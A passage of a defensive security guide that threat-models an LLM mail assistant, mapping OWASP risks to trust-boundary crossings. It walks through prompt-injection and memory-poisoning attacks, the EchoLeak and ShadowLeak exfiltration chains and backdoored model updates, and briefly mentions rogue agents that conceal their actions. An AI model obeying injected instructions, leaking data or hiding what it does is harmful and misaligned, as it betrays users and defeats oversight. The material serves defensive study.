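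Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* goes further and recommends treating agents like potential insider threats. It notes that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and may be a trusted colleague to one process and a hostile outsider to another. For a single request, the insider view leads to the same check as the unreliable-component view. The two views differ over sequences of requests, because an insider might split a forbidden action into several permitted ones, which is unlikely to happen by mistake.

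### Text whose author is hard to name

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, and an employee saves it in a shared folder. The file is now behind a company login, but an outsider wrote it. *SoK* contrasts hostile material such as web pages and emails with "vetted access-controlled corpora", and the protection in those corpora comes from the vetting. Access control limits who can open a folder but doesn't show who wrote the files in it. Magpie's maintainers treat the text on a private bug tracker as untrusted because a stranger may have written it, even though it is confidential.

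A store gets little protection from having nearly all its documents written by employees. Schneider's talk cites PoisonedRAG, a 2025 study in which more than 90 per cent of attacks on a simple search by meaning succeeded with only five planted documents among millions. Companies often combine several search methods and re-rank the results, which Schneider says weakens the effect without removing it.

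The third step of the procedure applies here, so the team should split the store into documents that an employee wrote or reviewed and everything else. The second part needs the same treatment at crossing 3 as a stranger's message gets at crossing 1. Schneider would also grade internal sources, so that the agent answers questions about finance, personnel or law using only documents from verified sources.

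Notes are harder to handle because the original hostile text may be gone. A stranger's message might say that a customer wants copies of all invoices sent to a new address, and the agent saves this as a customer preference. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which such a note has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request, such as sending an e-mail, whose wording is similar enough for the memory search to return the note. The agent may then add the attacker's address to the e-mail.

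The attacker needs very little access. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, the attacker adds text to one tool result in one session. The attacker can't change the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software, and does nothing in later sessions.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) breaks a successful attack into three steps: the agent stores something derived from the hostile text, a later query retrieves it, and it changes what the agent does. Memory software often summarises or rewrites what it stores, so the note may contain none of the attacker's wording, and a search for suspicious phrases can miss it. Attacks can also succeed when the model chooses what to save. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an attacker can write text that looks relevant and important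 enough to meet the memory's own criteria, and the agent then stores it without inspection.

The code that saves a note can check which texts were in the context at that moment, and the safe rule is to count all their authors as authors of the note. For an assistant that reads mail all day, this makes nearly every note outside text, which is inconvenient but accurate. An employee can restore trust in a useful note by reading and confirming it, and notes from sessions without outside text can keep the employee's trust level. Ordinary code has to attach the label. *AgentCap* can't compensate for a source mistakenly labeled as trusted, and the same would be true here.

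The risk is greater if all employees share one note store, because a note the assistant saves for one employee can later appear in another's context. Anyone who can email any employee can then influence everyone's assistant.

A team might add a second model, perhaps to summarise long threads before the main model reads them. The second model's output is no safer than its input. Magpie's maintainers list the output of other models as untrusted, and Schneider gives a cooperating agent the trust level of the least trusted input it has received. A summary of a customer's thread should therefore enter at crossing 1, as if the customer had written it. If code rejects everything the second model returns except "yes" or "no", the answer can still be wrong, but it cannot carry an instruction.

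Some boundaries last only until information is published. A security flaw reported to an open-source project stays secret until the project publishes its advisory. Magpie's documentation calls this boundary "temporal, not topological". The mail assistant has the same problem with the company's quarterly results, because the file stays in the same folder after publication and the diagram doesn't change. The team has to write down the condition for release at crossing 7, together with the evidence that satisfies it. In Magpie, that evidence is the web address of the published advisory, recorded in the tracker. A message saying that the results are out isn't enough, since the sender may be trying to get them early.

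### Schneider's five zones

Schneider divides an agent by the stages of its work:

- Input surfaces: every channel through which text enters the context.
- Planning and reasoning: where the model interprets a goal and picks tools.
- Tool execution: the database queries, file operations and other calls.
- Memory and state: the conversation, intermediate results and long-term storage.
- Inter-agent communication: messages between cooperating agents.

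He designed them for tracing an attack from one stage to the next, because he thinks reviewing components one by one misses too much. A reviewer could apply STRIDE to an assistant like Copilot and be satisfied with each part. The mailbox has authentication, the retrieval step filters what it fetches, only authorised people can change the system prompt, and the tool connectors check permissions. EchoLeak works anyway, because every step in the chain is something the system is supposed to do.

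His talk lists questions for each hand-off between stages. Between tool execution and memory, for instance, a team asks whether unvalidated tool output can get into permanent storage. Between memory and the next plan, it asks whether each memory has a record of its origin. Giving memory its own zone makes the delayed attack hard to overlook. The mail assistant's map is weaker here because its notes share a zone with the ticket system and only crossing 3 shows the danger.

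The five zones are less useful for working out who may ask for what. An employee's request, a stranger's message and a third-party tool description are all input surfaces, a zone the talk gives no trust. But the assistant has to take orders from somebody, so the mail assistant's map separates crossing 2 from crossing 1. The employee's screen and the recipients of outgoing mail have no zone. Schneider covers that gap with a separate test, Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which checks whether a session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three whenever it answers a customer.

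### MAESTRO's layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance. It divides the technology under an agent into seven layers. A team assigns its components to the layers, looks for threats in each one, and then looks for attacks that pass between them. In Huang's example, an attacker gets into the machines that run the agent (layer 4), plants false data in its store (layer 2), and so corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The mail assistant's parts would fall into the layers roughly like this:

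| Layer | Parts of the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The hosted language model |
| 2. Data operations | Document store, search index, stored notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Code that assembles the context, tool definitions |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and network |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring, approval screen |
| 6. Security and compliance | Gateway rules, credentials, logins |
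| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees, senders, outside services |

The fifth row shows a gap in the mail assistant's map, which leaves out logs. A log of tool calls may hold copies of customers' messages, and more staff may be able to read it than can read the inbox. A team that only follows the text through the agent may miss the logs, the servers and the approval screen, which it would find by working through the layers.

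The layers don't show who controls what, though, since the employee and a hostile sender are both in layer 7. *Templates*, which accompanies the MAESTRO playbook, notes that a tool server can belong to layer 3 for its tool definitions and to layer 4 for the machine it runs on, so a boundary around either layer would split the server. The playbook therefore adds a separate phase for trust zones after the team has assigned the layers. It suggests six common zones, including ones for public access, applications, data and outside integrations. At every crossing between zones, the team checks authentication, authorisation, input validation, output encoding, encryption, rate limits and logging, and rates the boundary strong, moderate or weak. The checks are useful, but one zone for all data would put the supplier's invoice, which an outsider wrote, in the same zone as the company's own price list.

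Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built the layers into TITO, a program that scans source code for threats. On a representative assistant with five tools, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats. Four of the threats were unvalidated crossings that each looked minor, but together they left data unchecked all the way from the user to the database. Leath and Huang say the layers had collapsed into a single implicit trust domain. However, their layer numbers are hard to apply consistently. They put tools in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another, while Huang's original layer 4 is the infrastructure underneath.

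They also argue that an agent's trust boundaries move at run time, because the model's output determines which ones a request crosses. The route does change from one request to the next. In the code they scanned, the model's output went to the tools without any permission check, so there was no fixed place to stop a bad request. But a gateway keeps the boundary fixed, because every tool call has to pass through crossing 4 whichever tool the model selects.

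The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for public review in June 2026, has ten layers instead of seven. They follow the architecture in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which has three groups. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. A team that has already filed its threats under the seven layers will have to renumber them if it moves to the new version, as it would with OWASP codes that lack a year.

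## Which OWASP risks arise at which boundary?

Checking the ten OWASP entries at each of the eight crossings gives 80 questions about the mail assistant. Most can quickly be answered "no", but the team should write down the reason each time, because an empty cell doesn't show whether somebody considered the question or forgot it. Respan similarly advises that security test categories nobody managed to test should be labeled as untested instead of counted as passes.

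The titles on the list are hard to answer with yes or no, so the team first turns each into a question.

| Entry | Question to ask at every crossing |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Could anybody put text here that changes what the model does? |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Could confidential data reach a person or a record here that should not have it? |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | Could a request here do more than the job requires? |
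| LLM04 Supply chain | Does anything arrive here that somebody outside the company built? |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | Could somebody plant false material here that the system will keep and reuse? |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | Could something cheap set off expensive work here? |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Would a person or a program act on a wrong answer here? |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | Could the developer's instructions or the tool descriptions get out here? |
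| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does a search by meaning decide what passes here? |
| LLM10 Improper output handling | Does another program display or run the model's text here? |

In the grid, T marks a threat and the last column gives the reason for the empty cells.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Why there is no threat at the other crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
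| LLM01 | T | T | T | | | | | T | By crossings 4 to 7 the model has already read the text. |
| LLM02 | | | T | T | T | | T | T | At 1 and 2 people send data they already have. At 6 employees see only what they may open, as long as the check at 3 works. |
| LLM03 | | | | T | T | | | | Text at 1 to 3 has no power of its own, and 6 and 7 only deliver results. A new tool from 8 can do nothing until the gateway's rules allow it. |
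| LLM04 | | | | | | | | T | Everything from suppliers arrives at 8. |
| LLM05 | | | T | | T | | | T | Text from 1 and 2 lasts for one conversation unless the assistant saves it, which happens at 5. Crossings 4, 6 and 7 add nothing that the model will look up later. |
| LLM06 | T | T | | T | | | | | Work starts at 1 or 2 and grows through calls at 4. Counting it there covers the rest. |
| LLM07 | | | | T | | T | T | | A false statement at 1 to 3 comes from its author, and 5 carries out what the model requested at 4. A worse model from 8 makes its errors at 4, 6 and 7. |
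| LLM08 | | | | | | T | T | | Elsewhere the hidden text stays with the company and the model's provider. |
| LLM09 | | | T | | | | | | The results of searches by meaning arrive only at 3. |
| LLM10 | | | | T | T | T | T | | At 1 to 3 and 8 the model's text does not go to another program. |

A reader could identify about eighteen of these 28 threats from the entry titles alone, but would have to read the entries to find the rest. For example, the title "Sensitive information disclosure" suggests crossing 7, where mail leaves the company. The entry also covers tool-call arguments and logs, so the risk applies at crossing 4 too, where the gateway might log a search for a customer's illness.

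It also applies at crossing 8, since the model's provider receives the whole context. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a testing guide from a firm that teaches hacking, mentions a November 2023 attack that extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200. If the provider trained a later model on the company's mail, anyone with access to that model could try the same attack.

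Some cells require a choice between entries. In 2023, tools had their own entry, insecure plugin design, which OWASP has since divided. What a tool may do now falls under excessive agency, and where it came from falls under supply chain, at crossing 8. Within excessive agency, surplus functions and missing confirmations arise at crossing 4, where the model makes a request, and surplus permissions arise at crossing 5, where the gateway logs in to a company system. A summary at crossing 6 can fall under two entries. It is misinformation if it is wrong, and improper output handling if the panel loads an image from an address in it, even if the text is accurate.

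Each T stands for at least one threat. These are the 28, in note form:

| Crossing | Entry | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM01 | A stranger's message contains an instruction that the model follows. |
| 1 | LLM06 | A stranger sends hundreds of long attachments, and the company pays for the model to read them. |
| 2 | LLM01 | An employee pastes a web page with characters that do not show on the screen but reach the model. |
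| 2 | LLM06 | An employee asks for a summary of ten years of mail. |
| 3 | LLM01 | A note saved from an old message changes a new reply. |
| 3 | LLM02 | The search returns a personnel file from a folder that somebody shared too widely. |
| 3 | LLM05 | An invoice in the shared folder supplies a false bank account. |
| 3 | LLM09 | The number of results reveals that files on a secret project exist. |
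| 4 | LLM02 | The gateway logs a search that contains a customer's private details. |
| 4 | LLM03 | The model requests an action that none of its tasks needs, and the gateway has a function for it. |
| 4 | LLM06 | The model repeats a failing search all night. |
| 4 | LLM07 | The model mistakes a complaint for an outage and requests an urgent ticket. |
| 4 | LLM10 | The gateway pastes the model's text into a command and runs it. |
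| 5 | LLM02 | The gateway copies a private message into a ticket that the whole company can read. |
| 5 | LLM03 | The gateway searches with an account that opens everybody's files. |
| 5 | LLM05 | The gateway saves a stranger's claim as a fact about a customer. |
| 5 | LLM10 | A ticket's title contains a script, which runs when a technician opens the ticket. |
| 6 | LLM07 | A summary omits a cancellation, and the employee ships the order. |
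| 6 | LLM08 | An employee who wants to misuse the assistant gets it to list its tools and rules. |
| 6 | LLM10 | The panel loads an image from an address that the model wrote. |
| 7 | LLM02 | A reply or an image request takes a contract to a stranger. |
| 7 | LLM07 | A reply quotes a price that has expired. |
| 7 | LLM08 | A reply tells a stranger which tools the assistant has. |
| 7 | LLM10 | A reply passes a hostile link from one customer's message to another customer. |
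| 8 | LLM01 | A tool's maker adds an instruction to the tool's description. |
| 8 | LLM02 | The provider trains a model on customers' messages. |
| 8 | LLM04 | A package update contains code that steals the gateway's credentials. |
| 8 | LLM05 | A new model version behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. |

HackerDNA explains how the threat under LLM09 happens. A search by meaning often runs over the whole index before the application checks permissions, so result counts, scores and response times can reveal documents that the user cannot open. The store's login checks can also have ordinary flaws. OWASP cites one in Milvus, a vector database, and one in RAGFlow, a retrieval system, both with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

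### From a vague threat to one that a team can test

"Prompt injection is possible" is true of any assistant that reads mail. Nobody can test it, because no result would show it to be false, and nobody can say when the work on it is done. To make it specific, the team adds an actor, a crossing, an action and a harm:

1. Actor: a stranger with no account at the company.
2. Crossing: the stranger sends a message to the inbox, so the text enters at 1.
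3. Action: the assistant searches for contracts and mails them to the stranger, which takes them out at 7.
4. Harm: a competitor learns what the company's customers pay.

A tester can set up a copy of the assistant with invented contracts, send it such a message and check whether any mail goes out to the tester's address. The outgoing mail is better evidence than the assistant's answer, since an attacker can also ask the model not to mention the mail. A single failed attempt shows only that one wording failed once, so the tester needs to try many wordings, each several times.

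The threat is close to a scenario in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, where a crafted message makes an assistant search the user's inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP's assistant only had to read mail, so removing its sending function would stop the forwarding without removing anything the user needed. The mail assistant here has to answer customers, so its designers can't remove sending, and they need the fuller sentence to identify which mail to prevent.

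Five threats written out in this way:

1. A stranger sends the inbox a message (crossing 1) that makes the assistant search for contracts and mail them to the stranger (crossing 7), so a competitor learns what the company's customers pay.
2. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails an invoice with a new bank account, and an employee files it in the shared folder. When a colleague asks the assistant where to send the next payment, the search returns that invoice (crossing 3) and the company pays the fraudster.
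3. A salesperson asks the assistant what a colleague earns. The gateway searches with an account that can open every file (crossing 5), and the salesperson reads a salary that only the personnel department may see.
4. The assistant answers a customer's question from last year's price list (crossing 7), and the company must either honour the old price or let the customer down.
5. Somebody who has taken over the account of a software package's maintainer publishes an update, which the company installs (crossing 8). The update copies the gateway's credentials, and the attacker reads the company's mail without needing the assistant at all.

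The third and fourth involve no outsider. In the fourth, the assistant itself makes an honest mistake, which a threat model that covers only attackers would miss.

The threats also need tests with different levels of access. Anyone who can send mail can test the first threat. Testing the fifth requires access to where developers build and install the software, so testing only through conversation with the assistant will never find it. Respan suggests sorting the tests by the access they need before starting, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for a good one.

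### Counting one attack once

The first threat falls in at least three cells of the grid. The stranger's text is prompt injection at crossing 1, the assistant's ability to mail any file to anybody is excessive agency at crossing 4, and sending the contract out is sensitive information disclosure at crossing 7. A team that counts each cell separately would report one attack with one loss as three risks, and might assign them to three people.

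OWASP's three rings help here because they separate causes (the outer ring), weaknesses that make an attack worse, and consequences (the centre). The team records one threat under the entry where the chain starts and lists the other entries beside it. The cells are still useful because each marks a place where a countermeasure could break the chain.

Misinformation can be a cause as well as a consequence, since a wrong answer can trigger a tool call. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists hallucination (false content that a model presents as fact) alongside prompt injection among the common triggers of that risk. A stranger's message, a planted document and the model's own mistake could therefore each lead the assistant to email a contract to the wrong person. It makes sense to record these as one threat with three causes if a single check on outgoing mail would stop all three. Each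 cause still needs its own test, because the check might depend on something that only an attacker would do.

Hidden context exposure is the clearest example of an entry that worsens others. Invicti reports that OWASP treats it as an amplifier, with a severity from informational to critical. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes how attackers use it for reconnaissance. They ask an assistant harmless-looking questions about what it can do, which tools it has and what it will refuse, then use the answers to plan a precise attack. Meiri's team at Akamai saw this in research on more than 170 working assistants, some of which resisted direct requests for secrets but still revealed how they worked. Akamai sells a product that detects such probing, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

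If a stranger could get the mail assistant to name its tools, the team can note this under the first threat. A password in the developer's instructions needs to be listed as a separate threat, because exposing it is a loss in itself.

The public records of EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mix causes and consequences. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software flaws, lists it as CVE-2025-32711 with the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which describes the consequence, but classifies the weakness as a kind of injection, which is the cause. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a narrower class, command injection. EchoLeak would therefore fall under LLM02 if sorted by title and LLM01 if sorted by weakness.

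Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, matched the steps of the attack, which began with a single e-mail, to five of the ten risks in the 2023 edition of the list. The 2026 names for these risks are prompt injection, excessive agency, improper output handling, sensitive information disclosure and misinformation. Misinformation is the loosest match. Copilot didn't mention the e-mail that had shaped its answer, so the answer was misleading about its source, but nobody was relying on it for a fact.

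### EchoLeak across the crossings

The attacker in EchoLeak had very little to start with. Only employees of the target organisation could use its Copilot, and the attacker had no account there. But the attacker could send mail to an employee, and Copilot could read whatever that employee could read. Reddy and Gujral's account, placed on the mail assistant's map, looks like this:

| Crossing | What happened | How the boundary held up |
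|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's message, worded like an ordinary business request, got into the context. | Failed: Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions let it through. |
| 2 | The employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. | Held: the request was legitimate. |
| 3 | The employee's own mail and files joined the message in the context. | Failed: nothing kept an outsider's text away from internal documents. |
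| 4 and 5 | Copilot searched with the employee's permissions. | Held: the employee was allowed to open everything it found. |
| 6 | The answer contained a web address with confidential data in it. | Failed: the filter for outside links missed the form that the model used. |
| 7 | The employee's screen requested the address automatically, and the data left. | Failed: the list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses. |

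The permission checks at boundaries 4 and 5 worked but did not stop the attack, because they compared Copilot's requests with the employee's rights, and the employee was allowed to access the files. The instruction to send the files outside came from the attacker's text, and no check covered the source of the instruction.

The attacker got past barriers Microsoft had put up at 1, 6 and 7, but there was no barrier at 3. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the attack would have failed by design if Copilot had never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They worked only from public reports and did not reproduce the attack, so their conclusion is an inference from the published design.

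Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs by April, finished them on its own servers in May, and disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers did not need to do anything, and there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw against them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. They also mention reports of new options that stop Copilot from using external messages in certain situations. The first change limits what passes through crossing 1. The second is closer to a boundary at crossing 3, but only for organisations that turn it on, and they lose useful answers when the relevant fact is in a customer's email.

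An earlier Copilot flaw was similar. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing e-mail that made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim Labs had a working attack that needed no click. It also arrived by e-mail and read the user's data, so the July fix had not ruled out that combination.

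Data can also leave without passing crossing 6. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an e-mail told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might record nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and the report of it gave no evidence of real victims. On the mail assistant's map, adding a web-browsing tool would let data leave this way, with the request passing through crossing 4 on its way to 7. The company's gateway could refuse the request there if the tool ran behind it instead of at the provider.

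### Which threats come first

For a single system, the team can rank threats by reach and harm. Reach covers who can start the threat and how much the assistant could then touch. Harm covers what the company or its customers would lose and whether they could get it back.

HackerDNA recommends testing in a similar order, first what the model can reach, then what it retrieves, then what its output affects. It leaves attempts to make a chat window produce something shocking until last because, although they make the best screenshots, it considers their findings the least valuable.

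GCVE's record of EchoLeak includes a short assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA reported no known exploitation, but judged that the attack can be automated and that its technical impact is total. These findings are enough to decide that a flaw is urgent.

Exact scores add less than they seem to. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both described a flaw that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. If two experienced organisations can differ by almost two points over one published flaw, a small team multiplying its own guesses will not get a reliable order from the decimals. Plain descriptions are easier to argue about:

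| Order | Threat | Who can start it | Harm | Starts under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contracts mailed to a stranger | Anybody with an e-mail account | Secrets leave for good | LLM01 |
| 2 | False bank account | Anybody who can get a file into the shared folder | Money leaves, perhaps for good | LLM05 |
| 3 | Stolen credentials | A supplier, or somebody who has broken into one | All the company's mail is open to the thief | LLM04 |
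| 4 | A colleague's salary | Any employee, even by accident | A private fact spreads inside the company | LLM03 |
| 5 | Expired price | Nobody; it happens by itself | A limited loss on one sale | LLM07 |

This ranking begins with the same risk as OWASP's but soon differs. Poisoning is fifth on OWASP's list but second here because the mail assistant answers payment questions from a folder that outsiders' files can get into. The salary threat arises from excessive agency, OWASP's third entry, but ranks fourth here because the harm stays inside the company. Excessive agency also contributes to the first threat, so one OWASP entry can contribute to both the most urgent threat and a minor one.

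The widest gap is in improper output handling, which OWASP ranks last. HackerDNA thinks it fell because developers already know how to fix it, which is a reason to do the work early despite its low rank. As long as the employee's panel loads images from any address the model writes, the first threat can succeed without any outgoing mail, as EchoLeak did, and a careful gateway won't help. The image threat at crossing 6 should therefore rank alongside the first threat until the developers change the panel.

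Unbounded consumption moves down, from sixth on the list to somewhere below these five. Strangers can make the assistant do expensive work, but a company notices a large bill, and the extra spending doesn't expose secrets.

Ordering threats by reach and harm ignores how often things go wrong. The assistant might quote an expired price every week, while nobody may ever try to steal the contracts. Misinformation came near the top of OWASP's incident record, which is a reason not to rank such errors last. The team can't measure how often attackers will try, but it can measure its own assistant's mistakes, for example by checking a few hundred past replies against the price list. If several are wrong, the small losses add up and the fifth threat should move up. It should also move up if the assistant starts quoting for large contracts, where a single wrong price could cost more than a stolen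 document.

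## What does the list miss when the model acts as an agent?

The ten questions in the mail assistant's grid may miss some threats from agents, because they come from a list that treats the model as a component of an application. A component takes in text and returns text, and other code decides what to do with the result. A model becomes an actor when developers give it tools, lasting memory and the right to carry out actions. For that case, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP tells teams in the 2026 edition to also use its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) released that second list on 10 December with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

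The mail assistant calls tools, keeps notes and sends mail, so it is an agent. Its team still needs the LLM list, because a stranger's text gets into its context just as it would with a simple chatbot.

### The agentic list on the mail assistant

The agentic list's codes start with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list. The meanings below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* for ASI01 to ASI07, and the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for ASI08 to ASI10.

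| Entry | Meaning | Does the LLM list cover it on the mail assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hostile content changes what the agent is trying to do. | Yes, as LLM01 at crossings 1, 2, 3 and 8. |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. | Partly. LLM03 catches tools and permissions the assistant doesn't need, but it needs to send mail. |
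| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, widens or leaks credentials it has inherited. | Partly. LLM03 catches an account that opens everybody's files, but can miss an employee's login that outlives its task. |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plug-in or other agent changes behaviour or exposes data. | Yes, as LLM04 at crossing 8, if the team includes parts that load while the assistant is running. |
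| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review. | Yes, as LLM10 at crossings 4 and 5. |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Poisoned notes or search results influence later behaviour. | Yes, as LLM01 and LLM05 at crossings 3 and 5. |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent accepts messages without authentication or protection. | No, though the threat only appears when the company adds a second agent. |
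| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal passes through automated systems and does more damage as it goes. | Partly. LLM07 covers a false ticket at crossing 4, but not what other systems do with the ticket. |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action. | Partly. LLM07 covers a wrong summary at crossing 6, but the employee's approval has no crossing number. |
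| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts on aims of its own or conceals what it does. | Partly. LLM03 limits the damage, but no entry covers concealment. |

Four entries add little here. The announcement illustrates goal hijack with EchoLeak, which the team has already recorded under prompt injection. Tool misuse adds more. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into mailing sensitive documents out of the company. Like the mail assistant, that agent may well need its mail tool, so checking whether it has too many tools doesn't reveal the problem.

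The announcement cites an incident at Replit, a coding platform, as an example of a rogue agent. If an agent can conceal its actions, its own account of them is poor evidence, so the team needs the gateway to log those actions.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries. The LLM list covers the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09) only partly or not at all. These gaps are easy to see in a design, but the announcement gives less evidence that they have caused harm.

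### When one agent trusts another's message

Suppose the company adds a payments agent to pay suppliers and lets the mail assistant send it messages. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the inbox and gives new bank details. The mail assistant tells the payments agent to use them for the July invoice, and the payments agent pays the fraudster.

ASI07 is mainly about messages that somebody forges or alters in transit. For example, an intruder on the company's network could pose as the mail assistant and write to the payments agent. A digital signature would stop this, because the intruder doesn't have the assistant's key. But the fraudster's request would pass the signature check, because the mail assistant did send it and the signature doesn't show whose words shaped the message.

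The payments agent should trust the message only as much as the least trusted author in the mail assistant's context, as with a summary from a second model. The payments agent can't read that context, so the mail assistant's gateway has to label the message to show that the context included a stranger's e-mail. The payments agent's gateway can then apply the same rule as when a stranger asks to change a bank account.

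The grid would find only part of this threat. The team would add a crossing for messages between the agents and correctly answer "yes" to the LLM01 question there, because a message can change what the payments agent does. But none of the ten questions covers how the receiver knows who sent a message. STRIDE covers this under spoofing, so a team that connects two agents should also apply the STRIDE questions to the new crossing.

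### Credentials that outlive the task

In the morning, the finance director asks the assistant to compare the budget with last year's board minutes. The gateway obtains an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the director's login, and uses it to open the minutes. The comparison takes five minutes, but the token remains valid for eight hours. In the afternoon, the assistant sorts the director's mail, and a message from outside contains an instruction to look up everybody's salary. The gateway still has the token, and the director is allowed to read the salaries, so the document store returns them.

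A reviewer who asks at crossing 5 whether a request could do more than the job requires might well answer "no", because the gateway uses the employee's own login, which fixed the salary threat in the previous section. That answer is correct for the morning's job, but the afternoon's job is sorting mail, and the login gives the request access to salaries that it doesn't need.

Delegation makes this worse. If the assistant passes the token to a helper agent that searches a single folder, the helper gets all the director's rights, and the store's log shows only the director's name. At crossing 5, the team therefore also needs to ask which task the credential is for, when it expires, and whether the program that receives it can pass it on.

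### Harm built from permitted steps

Suppose the gateway blocks any email that would send something from the contracts folder to an outsider. The ticket system, which is older than the assistant, sends a copy of each new ticket to the person who reported the problem.

1. A customer writes that an invoice looks too high and asks for a ticket. Hidden text in the message tells the assistant to put a rival customer's contract terms in the description (crossing 1). Customers may write to the inbox.
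2. The assistant requests a search for the rival's contract (4), the gateway runs it with the employee's login (5), and the terms enter the context (3). The employee may read contracts.
3. The assistant requests a ticket with the terms in its description (4), and the gateway opens it (5). The assistant may open tickets, and the ticket system is inside the company.
4. The ticket system mails the customer a copy, as it does for every ticket.

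The gateway never receives a request to send mail, so its rule about contracts doesn't apply. The grid includes a threat at crossing 5 in which private text ends up in a ticket the whole company can read. Somebody who looked only at that crossing would probably treat it as a small internal leak. Step 4 isn't on the map because the model has no part in it.

This sequence uses six numbered crossings. With eight crossings to choose from, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 ordered sequences of that length, so nobody can check them all. Most are impossible, but finding the possible ones would take far longer than building the rest of the threat model.

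Scenario-based modelling reduces the work by starting from something worth protecting. Schneider's five zones help a team trace an attack forward from the input. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, tested a method called eSTRIDE, which follows an asset instead:

1. List the assets, and rate how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matters.
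2. Mark on the diagram where each important asset comes from, where it goes, and what already protects it.
3. Follow each asset with at least one high rating along its whole path, and look for threats on the way.
4. Skip the classes of threat that can't affect a high rating. If only integrity matters, for example, denial of service can wait.

Contract terms have a high confidentiality rating and are supposed to go from the document store to an employee's screen. For an agent, the team should also trace the terms to every place where a tool could put them, such as a note, a ticket, a log or an outgoing message, and ask who can read them there and what might send them on. The team finds the automatic copy when it checks the ticket system.

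### How many threats do people find?

In a threat analysis, precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the analysts found.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how correct and complete the results of STRIDE were when 57 master's students used it over three years. Teams of three to five students analyzed a system for publishing newspapers online. They drew a data-flow diagram and checked each element against a catalogue of typical threats. In the first two years, two experts judged the reports. The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. In the third year, the system already had login and permission controls, and one expert judged four teams' reports.

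In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) asked 110 master's students to analyse a system of home sensors. Fourteen teams examined each element separately, and thirteen examined pairs of elements and the data passing between them.

| Study | Method | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | Element by element | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
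| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | Element by element | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Element by element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Pairs of elements | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The studies used different versions of STRIDE and counted missed threats differently, so the rise in recall from 0.36 to 0.62 doesn't show that students improved. In the newspaper study, the experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and didn't appear in the report. They didn't count threats missing from the catalogue, so recall measured against everything that could go wrong may be even lower.

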